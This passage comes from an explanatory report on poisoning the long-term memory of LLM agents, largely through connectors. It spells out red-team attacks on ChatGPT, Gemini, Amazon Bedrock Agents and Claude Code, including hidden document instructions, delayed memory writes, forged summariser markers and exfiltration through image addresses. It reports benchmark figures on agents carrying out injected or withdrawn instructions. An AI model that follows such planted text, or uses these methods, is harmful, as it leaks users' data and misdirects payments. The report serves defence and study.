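| One directly harmful entry | 45.37% |
| Several entries that are harmful only in combination | 51.73% |
| An entry that takes effect only in a particular situation | 76.72% |

An attacker might split an attack on the accounts agent across three messages. One would claim that the supplier has two accounts, another that the newer account clears payments faster, and the last would give that account's number. The attack works only if retrieval returns enough of these messages together, which limits its success rate. A delayed instruction might apply only to the month-end report. The high success rate for delayed instructions comes from tests that always supplied the triggering task, whereas a real attacker would have to wait for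 one.

Gao and colleagues also found that text from a tool or another agent corrupted later behaviour more often than text from the user. This matters for connectors because their data reaches the agent through tools. To check that the planted entries had caused the wrong responses, they removed those entries from retrieval and ran the requests again. Between 88.9% and 95.7% of the corrupted responses became clean, depending on the structure of the attack.

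### The effect over dozens of later sessions

Most of these tests make one carefully chosen request after the attack. *MemoryDojo* instead adds one hostile text to a tool result and lets the agent continue with ordinary tasks. It tests five memory systems on 155 sequences of 3 to 60 task sessions each. A judge counts the text as stored even if only part of its meaning survives, so the injection rate is somewhat generous. The benchmark then records whether the agent does what the attacker wanted in any later session.

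The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest OpenAI model among the agents tested. For the optimised attacks, another model repeatedly revised the attack text based on its results in practice runs with each memory system.

| Memory system | Injection rate, plain attack | Runs affected later, plain attack | Runs affected later, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 45.70% | 70.97% |
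| Graphiti | 98.39% | 24.73% | 30.11% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 16.67% | 50.54% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 14.52% | 39.78% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 38.71% | 66.67% |

Graphiti stored the attack almost as reliably as A-MEM, but the attack affected only about half as many runs. Graphiti keeps the full record of a session but returns facts extracted from it, which may omit the hostile text. Mem0 extracts facts when it writes to memory, and lost the attack's meaning in about 40% of runs. Gao and colleagues also found a store of extracted facts more robust than one that kept whole passages. Extraction seems to remove some attacks as a side effect, though an attack that is itself a short fact, such as an account number, should survive better than a long instruction.

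*MemoryDojo* also separates persistence from propagation. Persistence means that a later session retrieves a poisoned entry that the memory system wrote or changed right after the attack. Propagation means that the later session retrieves poison from an entry that the system wrote or rewrote after that. This can happen when the agent retrieves the hostile instruction, carries it out, and saves a record of doing so. The benchmark excludes retrieved memories from each new write, so the system cannot spread poison just by saving old memories again.

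With plain attacks, copies of the poisoned entry appeared in 18–40% of the sessions that retrieved any poison, depending on the memory system, and with optimised attacks in 37–63%. The original usually appeared alongside them. Several entries that agree may make the instruction look like established practice, and deleting only the original would leave the copies in use.

Existing memories also weakened the attacks in another test, where each memory system began with about 50 harmless conversations and then worked through tasks from several domains. Letta retrieved poison in 7.94% of later tasks, down from 55.66% in the same kind of sequence without the earlier conversations, and the attacks had no later effect on any of its runs. Memora was less resistant. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in only 5.32% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45.16% of runs. The share of affected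 runs is probably the more useful number for a company worried about a single large payment.

### Newer models and single-session scores

Many of the models in these studies are old or small by late 2026 standards. *MemoryDojo* used GPT-5.6-Sol only to optimise the attacks, so it has no success rate for attacks against that model. The results give little reason to assume that one model will be safer across all products. With the optimised attacks on Letta, GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the attacker's aim in 46.26% of later tasks and GPT-5.4-mini in 4.94%. With Memora, the rates were 29.76% for Luna and 48.66% for GPT-5.4-mini. Luna was at a disadvantage in both cases because the optimiser had refined the attacks against it.

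AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two established benchmarks for prompt injection, test whether hostile text hijacks an agent in the session where the agent reads it. An agent that does well on such a test may still follow the attack later, once the text is stored in memory. In *MemoryDojo*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Memora followed the optimised attack immediately in 16.13% of runs, and in at least one later session in 51.61%. GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti showed the opposite pattern, following the attack immediately in 50.54% of runs and later in only 2.15%. If a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, gives only a single-session score for prompt injection, a buyer cannot infer from it how the model will behave with a poisoned memory.

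## Which products have been shown to be vulnerable, and has anyone exploited them?

Researchers have planted false or hostile memories in ChatGPT, Gemini, a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock and the coding agent Claude Code. They attacked their own accounts and test systems and mostly describe individual attacks that worked, so there are no success rates to compare with those from the benchmarks. Outside these tests, Microsoft found companies trying to plant memories that promote their products. A limited search of news reports up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of a criminal poisoning an agent's long-term memory.

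### ChatGPT: documents, images and web pages

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that outside content could write to ChatGPT's memory. His post *ChatGPT*, on the blog Embrace The Red, describes three entry points. One was a connector that let ChatGPT open files in Google Drive and OneDrive, and it is the most similar to the accounts agent's inbox. When Rehberger referred to a Google Doc in a conversation, ChatGPT followed the instructions in it, saved each bullet point as a separate memory, and recalled them in a new conversation. Hostile content could also make ChatGPT delete all its memories.

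An uploaded image also worked. A web page did not work at first, because ChatGPT read the page but did not call the memory tool. Rehberger found two unreliable ways around this. He concluded that the software had no firm rule against saving memories after reading a web page, and that the refusals probably came from the model itself.

In June he reported a more damaging version, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The stored entry was an instruction to leak the user's conversations. In each later chat, ChatGPT's answers looked normal, but it also displayed an invisible image from the attacker's server. It put the user's messages and its own replies into the image's web address, so loading the image sent them to the attacker. OpenAI had introduced a check on such addresses in 2023, but only for the web version, and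 Rehberger's attack used the macOS app.

### Gemini: a memory saved after the user agrees

Gemini generally does not call sensitive tools while it is processing untrusted content, and this precaution seemed to cover the memory tool. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, 2025) describes how Rehberger got past it by delaying the write to memory until the user's next message. He reported the problem to Google in December 2024.

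He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions, and asked for a summary. Gemini's summary included a request to save certain facts if the user gave a short reply such as "yes", and ended by asking whether the user wanted to learn more. When he agreed, Gemini acted as if he had asked it to save the facts. Its memory now held a false age of 102 and the belief that the earth is flat, and it had access to the false age when he asked how old he was. This trick fits the class that Dash and colleagues call conditional commands.

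A careful user could have caught this attack, because the conditional request appeared in the summary and Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory. Rehberger expects such requests to become harder to spot as responses get longer.

### Amazon Bedrock Agents: a poisoned session summary

In October 2025, *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, Unit 42, demonstrated an attack on the memory of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to build their own agents. The attack targets the summary that a model writes at the end of each session if the developer has turned memory on. The service can keep this summary for up to 365 days, and it adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

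The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon's default prompts and its Nova Premier model. In their scenario, an attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a national parks guide that contains hidden text. The assistant described the guide and did nothing unusual, because the hidden text was written for the model that later summarised the session.

That model receives the conversation, including the fetched web page, between two markers. The hidden text contained forged copies of the markers, so the conversation appeared to end partway through the page and the attacker's instructions appeared to be part of the summariser's own. An invented exchange then repeated the attacker's instructions. This resembles the forged user labels that Dabirsiaghi tested on coding agents, except that Bedrock saves the summary to long-term memory without any further step.

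Amazon's default summarising prompt may have helped the attacker. It requires the summary to cover the user's goals and the assistant's actions but allows other topics, and it instructs the model never to forget any detail. The model put the attacker's instructions under a third topic that it invented.

When the user returned several days later to book a flight, the assistant booked it correctly but also used its web-reading tool to send the booking details to the attacker's server. The researchers had given each user a separate memory, so the attack affected only the person who shared the link.

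### Claude Code: memory files overwritten during an installation

Cisco's attack on Claude Code, which OWASP says Cisco's researchers named MemoryTrap, reached memory through a program running on the user's machine. The user asks Claude Code to set up a software project, the agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. One package runs a script during installation, which is a normal feature of the npm package system. The script overwrites the memory file of every project on the computer.

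The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt. The script also changed a hook so that the attacker's text entered the context before every prompt. It altered the user's command-line settings to turn memory back on if the user had disabled it. Cisco then asked the agent where to store an API key. The agent recommended saving it in the project's source code, advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning.

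The script corrupted the store without going through the agent's write function. Someone who can run a program as the user can do plenty of other damage, so MemoryTrap is weaker evidence of what a hostile email or document could achieve than the ChatGPT and Bedrock cases are. Cisco's post demonstrates persistence across projects and sessions on one machine. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, an interview with one of the Cisco researchers, presents the case as showing how a poisoned memory can spread between users, which the post does not demonstrate.

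Attackers can also reach a memory store through conventional hacking. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that NebuSec researchers used a crafted web page to run code inside Meta's Muse assistant, and could then change what a user had told it to remember. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published them, and TechRadar reports no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

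*Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at the security company Darktrace used a stolen key to add a memory store to a victim's Claude workspace. They used files in the store to send commands to Claude Code and collect the results. The traffic went to the same Anthropic address that the agent already used, so it looked like ordinary work. Darktrace has not seen criminals use the method.

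### What the vendors changed

The table gives each vendor's position when the researchers published. ChatGPT and Gemini in particular may behave differently now.

| Product | Vendor's assessment | What the vendor changed | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI closed the May 2024 report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability | In September 2024, version 1.2024.247 closed the leak through images | A web page or document could still write a memory |
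| Gemini | Google rated the likelihood and impact as low | No fix announced, though the product team might still make one | The attack as demonstrated |
| Bedrock Agents | Amazon considered the risk easy to reduce with existing features | No change reported | The attack on agents whose developers left those features off |
| Claude Code | Anthropic fully trusts the user of the machine, and therefore scripts running as that user | Version 2.1.50 took user memories out of the system prompt | A script running as the user could still rewrite the memory files |

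OpenAI closed a route by which data left the app, and Anthropic reduced the authority a memory has once the agent loads it. Neither change prevented the false memory from being written. Both limit what a hostile instruction can do, but they would do little against a false bank account number, which causes harm when the agent copies it into a payment.

Anthropic's argument is partly convincing for MemoryTrap. A program with the user's permissions can already alter the user's files, and Anthropic holds users responsible for vetting the packages they install. The argument is harder to apply to ChatGPT, where Rehberger had only mentioned a document. He disputed OpenAI's classification, arguing that untrusted content should not be able to add or delete a user's memories, whatever the problem is called.

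Amazon's answer depends on which protections the developer has switched on. Unit 42 tested without Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, and agrees that the filter and a default check on user input can stop this particular attack, but it gives no success rate with them on. A company that rents an agent built on Bedrock would therefore have to ask the supplier which protections are active.

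### Companies that promote themselves through memory

The clearest attempts on real users came from businesses. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its researchers had reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts intended to make an assistant remember a company favourably. These came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one of the companies was a security vendor. (The post's introduction gives the totals as "over 50" prompts and 14 industries.)

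The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in, which tells it to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. The most aggressive prompts contained complete marketing copy. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company needs little technical skill to add one to its website.

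Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning. The instruction reaches the assistant in the user's own message, not as outside content from a connector. A rule against saving memories from documents or web pages might not apply, because the request appears to come from the user.

Microsoft's figures count attempts, not successful writes. The researchers examined links in emails and do not report how many people clicked them or how many assistants saved the entry. The number of distinct prompts also does not show how many people received them, since one prompt could appear in a single email or in thousands. Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its claim that the technique is "already widespread" is reasonable for attempts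 by marketers, but not established for successful writes. The post's most alarming example is a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned recommendation.

### The evidence on criminal use

Nine months later, IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported a more cautious view from David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia. He said that memory poisoning had mainly been demonstrated by researchers and that attackers were not yet using it broadly.

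Kasabji and Microsoft can both be right, because they describe different groups. Microsoft attributes every case it found to a real business and says that none involved hackers or scammers. A business that plants a flattering memory is technically attempting memory poisoning, but a team that tracks criminals has little reason to count it. His statement also concerns broad use, so a few undiscovered criminal cases would not contradict it.

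Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes the closest thing to a criminal attack. The company Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer, aimed at OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Coding agents usually read and follow project instructions in files with this name. The file contained instructions to install a package from a known malicious campaign, and Forever's software blocked the attempt. Nobody knows how the file got there, although a website can save one to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.

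In Forever's tests, mostly with a harmless substitute for the package, Codex carried out the instructions in more than 90% of attempts. It first changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so every later session would run the attacker's command. This would fit OWASP's broad view of ASI06, which includes local configuration files. But the settings file was not part of the agent's long-term memory, and the attack on the customer failed.

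Criminals do attack agents by other means. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reported that a security audit of 2,857 add-on skills for OpenClaw found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 included instructions to install fake prerequisites designed to steal passwords and other data.

In September 2026, attackers compromised two packages that give agents long-term memory, according to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), a summary of a report by The Hacker News. One of the packages could run the attackers' code whenever an agent recalled a memory. The attackers used this access to steal passwords and access keys, and the summary doesn't mention any altered memories.

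Theft of this kind probably explains some of criminals' lack of interest in memory poisoning, because they can use a stolen key immediately, while a false memory helps them only if the agent later relies on it. Memory poisoning should become more attractive as companies let agents make payments with less human checking, because a single false entry could then be worth more than a password.

The lack of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that none has happened. If the accounts agent paid the fraudster on 27 March, the company would probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud. It would learn that memory was involved only if someone asked where the agent got the account number, and by then the email that supplied it would be more than three weeks old.

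## How can a connector corrupt memory without an attacker?

If the company traced the accounts agent's wrong number, it might find an honest supplier and a connector that works as its developer intended. Stored content can become wrong when its source changes, a connector's fields change meaning, a summary omits a condition, or the agent saves its own mistake as a lesson.

### The source changes and the memory doesn't

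On 2 March, the agent saves the packaging supplier's correct account number. On 16 March, the supplier changes banks and the finance department updates its supplier file. Nothing updates the agent's copy, so on 27 March, the agent enters the closed account's number in the payment.

Sometimes an agent receives new information but doesn't connect it with what it has stored. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date without openly contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg months later. Gemini-3.1-Pro did best among the models without a memory system, with 55.2% of answers correct, while GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. Newer models may do better. For the simpler changes, Gemini recognised that the old fact was outdated 92% of the time when asked directly, but only 30% of the time when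 the question assumed the fact was still true. A clerk who tells the agent to pay a supplier's "usual account" makes the same kind of assumption.

Memory systems often keep both the outdated entry and the new one. When Chao and colleagues tested a system called LightMem, the old entry was among the closest matches to the new evidence in 60.5% of cases, but the system judged that only 3.3% of those old entries needed an update. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a search by relevance may keep returning an outdated entry because it is still about the right subject.

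A model can still answer incorrectly with the correction in its context if the outdated fact is there too. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models four numbered statements per question and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the context contained the latest fact and three unrelated ones. When the outdated fact took the place of an unrelated one, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Often the outdated fact was true in the real world and the correction was invented, so the models' general knowledge may explain some of these errors.

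### A field or a tool changes its meaning

Suppose an invoice connector reports amounts before tax, and the agent has saved a procedure that adds 20%. When the connector reports £1,000, the agent correctly pays £1,200. The connector's developer then changes the field to include tax. The connector now reports £1,200 for the same invoice, the agent still adds 20%, and the company pays £1,440.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that in GitHub's connector for agents, a request that gives only a name for a new code repository creates a public one in version 1.3.0 and a private one in version 1.4.0. An agent that learned the short request on the newer version could therefore publish confidential code if the company went back to the older one. The paper also reports changes that a comparison of tool descriptions would miss. For example, one version of a database connector carried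 out a request to alter data in read-only mode, and a later version refused the same request.

A connector's responses can also change while its version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical queries to 16 connector servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, the responses of seven tools differed from the originals, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. Some of these differences are harmless, because one of the seven tools reports current conditions, which ought to change. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that interface changes invalidate stored instructions for using a tool, and that developers rarely track versions in those records.

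A connector can also supply wrong data when nothing about it has changed. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a car-listing service whose documentation gave the possible conditions as "used or new", although the service also accepted certified pre-owned. Agents told to find certified cars requested used ones in all 23 cases. The service returned plausible listings of the wrong kind and no error. An agent that saved such a result would have a false memory from a legitimate source.

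### A summary drops a condition

A clerk tells the agent to pay a supplier's March invoice without a purchase order because the ordering system is down. The session's summary records that this supplier doesn't need purchase orders, and the agent saves the summary. In April the agent pays the supplier's invoice for something nobody ordered.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often seven models broke rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, after compaction. No model broke a rule while the rule's full text was in the context, but after one compaction the models broke rules in 30% of runs. To check the cause, Chen gave one model a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the model never broke it.

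Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules and by 6 for general safety norms, such as not exposing private data, which models often follow without instructions. An accounts department's approval limits are company-specific, so they are the kind of rule most at risk. However, the test used deliberately short summaries, and violations were less common when summaries could be longer. Compaction also did not remove rules in the protected system prompt. The rules were lost in these runs without an attacker, although an attacker can cause the same loss on purpose.

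Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a similar loss in long programming tasks with larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The first summary omitted about one of the task's three rules against cheating, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real users' sessions, instructions about how to work or what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent can recover its progress from files on disk, but a user's restriction may exist only in the conversation. For the two models with the largest context windows, task scores changed little with how early compaction ran, so a company that monitors only task completion could miss the lost instructions.

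### An agent saves its own mistake

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that must change a travel reservation under rules that prohibit paying with travel certificates. The agent tries a certificate, and the system rejects it. The agent attributes the rejection to the order of its steps and saves advice to reorder them and try again. The next agent to read that advice will attempt the same prohibited payment.

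*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measured the effect of such errors by comparing a driving agent that reused its own past runs with versions whose stored runs contained no errors. The agent with uncorrected records did worse under every storage strategy. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) tested a single belief more directly. One agent had noted that it couldn't reliably build towers by placing blocks and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased the note, its towers became significantly taller.

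Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, explain how a mistake could outlast the entry that contained it. If a false rule leads the agent to act wrongly and the software records the action, the agent can derive the same rule from that record even after the original rule is deleted. On one set of household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 41.6% of the time with only records of past runs and 33.3% when it also had saved lessons. Lessons helped in other combinations of model and task. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records and writing fresh guidance for each task, which raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate on the household tasks to 54.7%.

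*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports an experimental loop in which an agent's memory store became 99% false. After the starting state, the agent wrote every false record itself, in good faith, from what it had read.

### Withdrawn policies that still govern decisions

Agents may keep following a rule after the company has officially withdrawn it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested this on five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. Some of these systems mark a replaced fact as invalid but keep it, which preserves a history for auditors.

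The study has nine scenarios. In eight, an old policy permits something that its replacement forbids, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, deleting all backups after a suspected breach, or letting one operator transfer up to $1,000,000. In the ninth, an instruction to grant access has been withdrawn. The agent received an ordinary question, retrieved up to ten records in most systems, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The researchers ran each scenario ten times on each of nine models. The agent saw only the text of the records, without dates or status, so it had no indication which of the two conflicting policies was in force.

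The researchers either wrote both policy records directly, marking the old one as withdrawn where the system supported this, or supplied ordinary text and left the system to detect the change.

| Memory system | Records written directly: what the agent received | Unsafe actions | Ordinary text: scenarios in which the system recorded the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Both policies, the withdrawn one first | 44.2% | 4 of 9 |
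| mem0, set to return expired records | Both policies, the withdrawn one first | 42.1% | 0 of 9 |
| mem0, default setting | Current policy only | 0% | 0 of 9 |
| langmem | Current policy only | 0% | 0 of 9 |
| cognee | Current policy only | 0% | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Direct writing not possible | n/a | 6 of 9, but applications could not see the status |

In the two configurations that returned both policies, the withdrawn policy led to the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). By default, mem0 withheld the old policy when it had an expiry mark, so Shen and colleagues' claim in their abstract that no system enforces withdrawal by default is too strong. Their conclusion that no system enforces it in every case fits the results better.

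The rates ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-5.5 took the unsafe action in 33.3% of trials. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when the system prompt contained no relevant rule and in 12.9% when it forbade the action, but the two groups of trials used different scenarios. The old policies also tended to have more absolute wording, which probably helped them rank first. A company whose new policies are worded as absolutely as its old ones might see lower rates.

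Excluding records marked as withdrawn eliminated the unsafe actions in these trials. Instructing the model to ignore replaced facts only reduced unsafe actions to 37.2%, because the model could not identify which facts had been replaced.

The exclusion worked less well once an agent had recorded a decision based on the old policy. When the researchers stored such decisions in Graphiti as current records, the next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, even with the withdrawn policy excluded. The rate was 7.5% when Graphiti processed the decisions in its normal way, which kept few of them as current. Without the exclusion, a second agent acting as a reviewer chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of the cases where the first agent had done so, because it read the same store.

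### Remedies for honest drift

Expiry dates suit facts with a predictable life, such as a price quotation or a temporary exception. They don't help when a supplier changes banks before the date arrives. Each memory also has to carry the date of the original information, because an agent that saves a two-year-old email today can make it look new. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside the current value from an authoritative tool. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, ignored a plain outdated note but followed it in up to 100% of trials when it looked newer than the current value.

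The company can use version checks to identify when stored procedures need review after a connector update. The checks should include a test query with a known answer, such as one for an old invoice whose total the finance department has confirmed, because a connector's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same.

The best remedy for a changed account number is to re-read the source just before acting, provided that the agent uses the new value and discards the old one. The agent should reload a rule from its original text, not from the summary. Chen found that reinserting the rules after each compaction stopped the violations in the main tests. An agent's own mistaken lesson has no outside source to re-read, so someone has to compare it with what happened.

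These remedies assume that the source is honest. A fraudster can put today's date on an email containing a false number, the mail connector's version will be unchanged, and re-reading the email will return the same number. Shen and colleagues point out the opposite weakness in checks on who wrote a record, which would pass a withdrawn policy because the company itself wrote it.

### Telling drift from attack

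None of these studies measures how reliably an investigator can tell accidental drift from an attack, so the signs below are inferred from how each kind of error arises.

| What to check | Points towards drift | Points towards an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The source's owner, through contact details already on file | Confirms the change, or confirms that the old value was once right | Knows nothing about the stored value |
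| Who benefits | Nobody in particular | One party, such as the holder of the new account |
| The source's history | The stored value was once correct | The value was never correct |
| Other entries from the same connector | Many went wrong in the same way after an update | Only one supplier or one kind of decision is affected |
| The original text | Ordinary content, perhaps with a condition that the summary lost | Instructions to the agent, forged labels or suspicious repetition |

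The owner's answer is probably the most useful sign, as long as the investigator doesn't call a phone number from the suspect email to get it. The other signs can mislead. An honest error may happen to benefit a supplier, and an attacker who controls a connector can corrupt many entries at once. An attacker can also plant a plausible false fact without giving the agent any instructions. Even an entry the agent wrote itself may come from an earlier attack. For example, an agent that paid the fraudster could save a note that the payment succeeded.

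### Acting before the cause is clear

Suppose that on the morning of 27 March, the finance department notices that the agent's account number for a supplier differs from the one in the supplier file. The supplier may take two days to reply, but the payment run is that afternoon. Using the agent's number would send the money to the wrong account, whether the cause was fraud or an old email. If the agent keeps working, it may also save new records based on that number.

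The company should therefore hold payments to that supplier and keep the agent from using the entry while somebody investigates. It should also save a copy of the entry before correcting it, because overwriting the number could erase the date and source needed to find the cause. If the supplier confirms an innocent explanation, the payment will only be late, whereas money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

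## Can poisoned content be stopped before it is stored or retrieved?

Current defences stop some poisoned content, but they catch commands much more often than plausible false statements. Software can try to stop the fraudster's account number at four points. A filter can scan the email when the connector delivers it on 2 March. A write policy can forbid the agent to save bank details, and a scoring system can judge the proposed memory by its source and content. A screen can check the stored entry when the agent retrieves it on 27 March.

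### Scanning what the connector delivers

Most input filters are meant to detect prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on the memory attacks in MPBench. PIGuard and CommandSans use small classifiers with 86 million and 279 million parameters, respectively. DataFilter uses a specially trained model with 8 billion parameters, and PromptArmor prompts a general model with 70 billion parameters to look for injected instructions.

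The table gives each detector's true positive rate (the share of attacks it flagged) and false positive rate (the share of harmless texts it flagged). The researchers also retrained two detectors on memory poisoning and adapted PromptArmor to it.

| Detector | True positives | Strong-signal attacks flagged | Weak-signal attacks flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
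| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

The original PromptArmor has the best balance between catching attacks and leaving harmless texts alone. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks, so a text it flags here is less likely to be an attack than one it passes. The overall detection rates also depend on the mix of attacks, and the figures imply that about three in five were strong-signal. If an attacker sent only plausible facts, as the fraudster did, PromptArmor would catch 42.50% of them, compared with 67.67% of attacks overall.

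After retraining, PIGuard became much better at finding weak-signal attacks, and CommandSans raised far fewer false alarms. But PromptArmor got slightly worse, and no version caught even half of the weak-signal attacks. Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining doesn't meaningfully improve detection, which slightly understates the gains for PIGuard and CommandSans.

A filter can catch an attack worded as a command but miss the same attack worded as a polite request. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested both versions of each GhostWriter message. In one example, the commanding email orders the agent to copy an outside address on client correspondence. The polite email introduces the owner of that address as a new colleague in records and asks the reader to include her. PromptArmor, running on an OpenAI model, flagged 85% of the commanding messages and 6% of the polite ones. DataFilter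 flagged no messages of either kind.

### The base rate of poisoned input

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to all the harmless mail a company receives. If π is the share of inputs that are poisoned, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a connector delivers 100,000 inputs and 1 in 1,000 is poisoned. PromptArmor would flag about 68 of the 100 poisoned inputs and miss 32. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 999. Only 68 of the 1,067 alarms, about 6%, would be real. A person who spent two minutes on each alarm would need nearly 36 hours to check them all. About 1 input in 70 would have to be poisoned for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rates.

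By the same arithmetic, retraining PIGuard seems to add too many false alarms for the few extra attacks it detects. Before retraining, it would detect 38 attacks and raise 330 false alarms, so about 10% of its alarms would be real. After retraining, it would detect 48 attacks and raise about 5,325 false alarms, so fewer than 1% would be real.

PromptArmor's 1% false alarm rate is uncertain. The published percentages appear to come from about 300 harmless texts, so the rate would be based on just three false alarms. The true rate could easily be 0.5% or 2%.

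A company can make false alarms less disruptive by choosing a milder response. If the filter blocks every flagged email, the accounts department loses 999 genuine messages. If the agent may read a flagged email but not save anything from it, a false alarm loses only the memory the agent would have saved. A malicious email can still affect the current session, but the attack can't use that email to reach later sessions.

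### Limiting what the agent may save

A narrow write policy specifies what the agent may store and what it must leave out. Dash and colleagues call this the simplest first line of defence. Their evidence is that OpenClaw, which has a more conservative policy than HERMES, has a lower injection rate, but the two agents also differ in other ways.

The accounts agent's policy could allow it to remember which clerk handles a supplier and how the supplier formats its invoices, but forbid it to save bank details, approval limits or permissions. The agent would then look up the account number in the finance department's supplier file for every payment. It would lose very little useful memory, because that file is already a better source for the number. Preferably, the software should enforce the policy as a rule, since a model that applies a written policy can misjudge whether an email falls under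 it.

Source separation restricts memories by origin instead of subject. Dash and colleagues propose keeping outside content apart from authenticated user input when the agent decides what to save. For example, the agent would save a clerk's statement that a supplier needs purchase-order numbers on its invoices, but if the same statement came from an email, the agent would ignore it or hold it until a clerk confirmed it. They also recommend filters that distinguish trusted from untrusted text during compaction, so that the email's claim can't enter memory through a summary. They didn't test either measure.

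Source separation can greatly limit what an assistant remembers if its work consists of reading mail. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, the simulated working week contains 32 events, all of them emails or calendar invitations. An agent that saved nothing from its connectors would remember none of that week. An agent that trusted internal mail could remember much of it, provided the software can tell which mail is really internal.

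Gao and colleagues tested the extreme case, a control that rejects every new memory. It blocked every attack, and the agent gave the attacker's intended response in only 3.70% of runs. Some of those runs were probably scored incorrectly, because the evaluator compares words and no poisoned text was stored. However, when a task depended on a genuine update, the agent answered correctly only 2.20% of the time.

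### AM-Sentry's write policies

AM-Sentry, the defence in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, has three write policies of increasing strictness. Each can run with or without a screen at retrieval, which makes six configurations.

The first policy, S₁, asks a model whether the proposed memory will be useful. It doesn't consider safety at all. S₂ asks the model for four scores between 0 and 1: the identifiability of the origin (o), the reliability of the information (r), the type of content (t) and its future utility (u). Ordinary code then calculates

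U = 0.6u + 0.4r  and  V = t(1 − o),

and admits the memory if its usefulness U is above 0.4 and its vulnerability V is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for internal mail, 0.5 for a client, 0.2 for an untrusted sender and 0 for an unknown source.

These weights provide almost no protection against the fraudster. If the model classifies the account number as contact information from a client, V is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. V would be only 0.1 even if the source were unknown. If the model rates the number as essential, U is at least 0.6 however unreliable the source, so S₂ saves it. A direct instruction that appears to come from a client has a V of 0.5 and can also pass.

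S₃ uses a checklist of seven items. The most important is whether the content could change the agent's behaviour, for example by redirecting communications or enabling an unauthorised action. A score below 0.6 on this item leads to immediate rejection. Otherwise the code combines the other six:

F = 0.6C + 0.4N,

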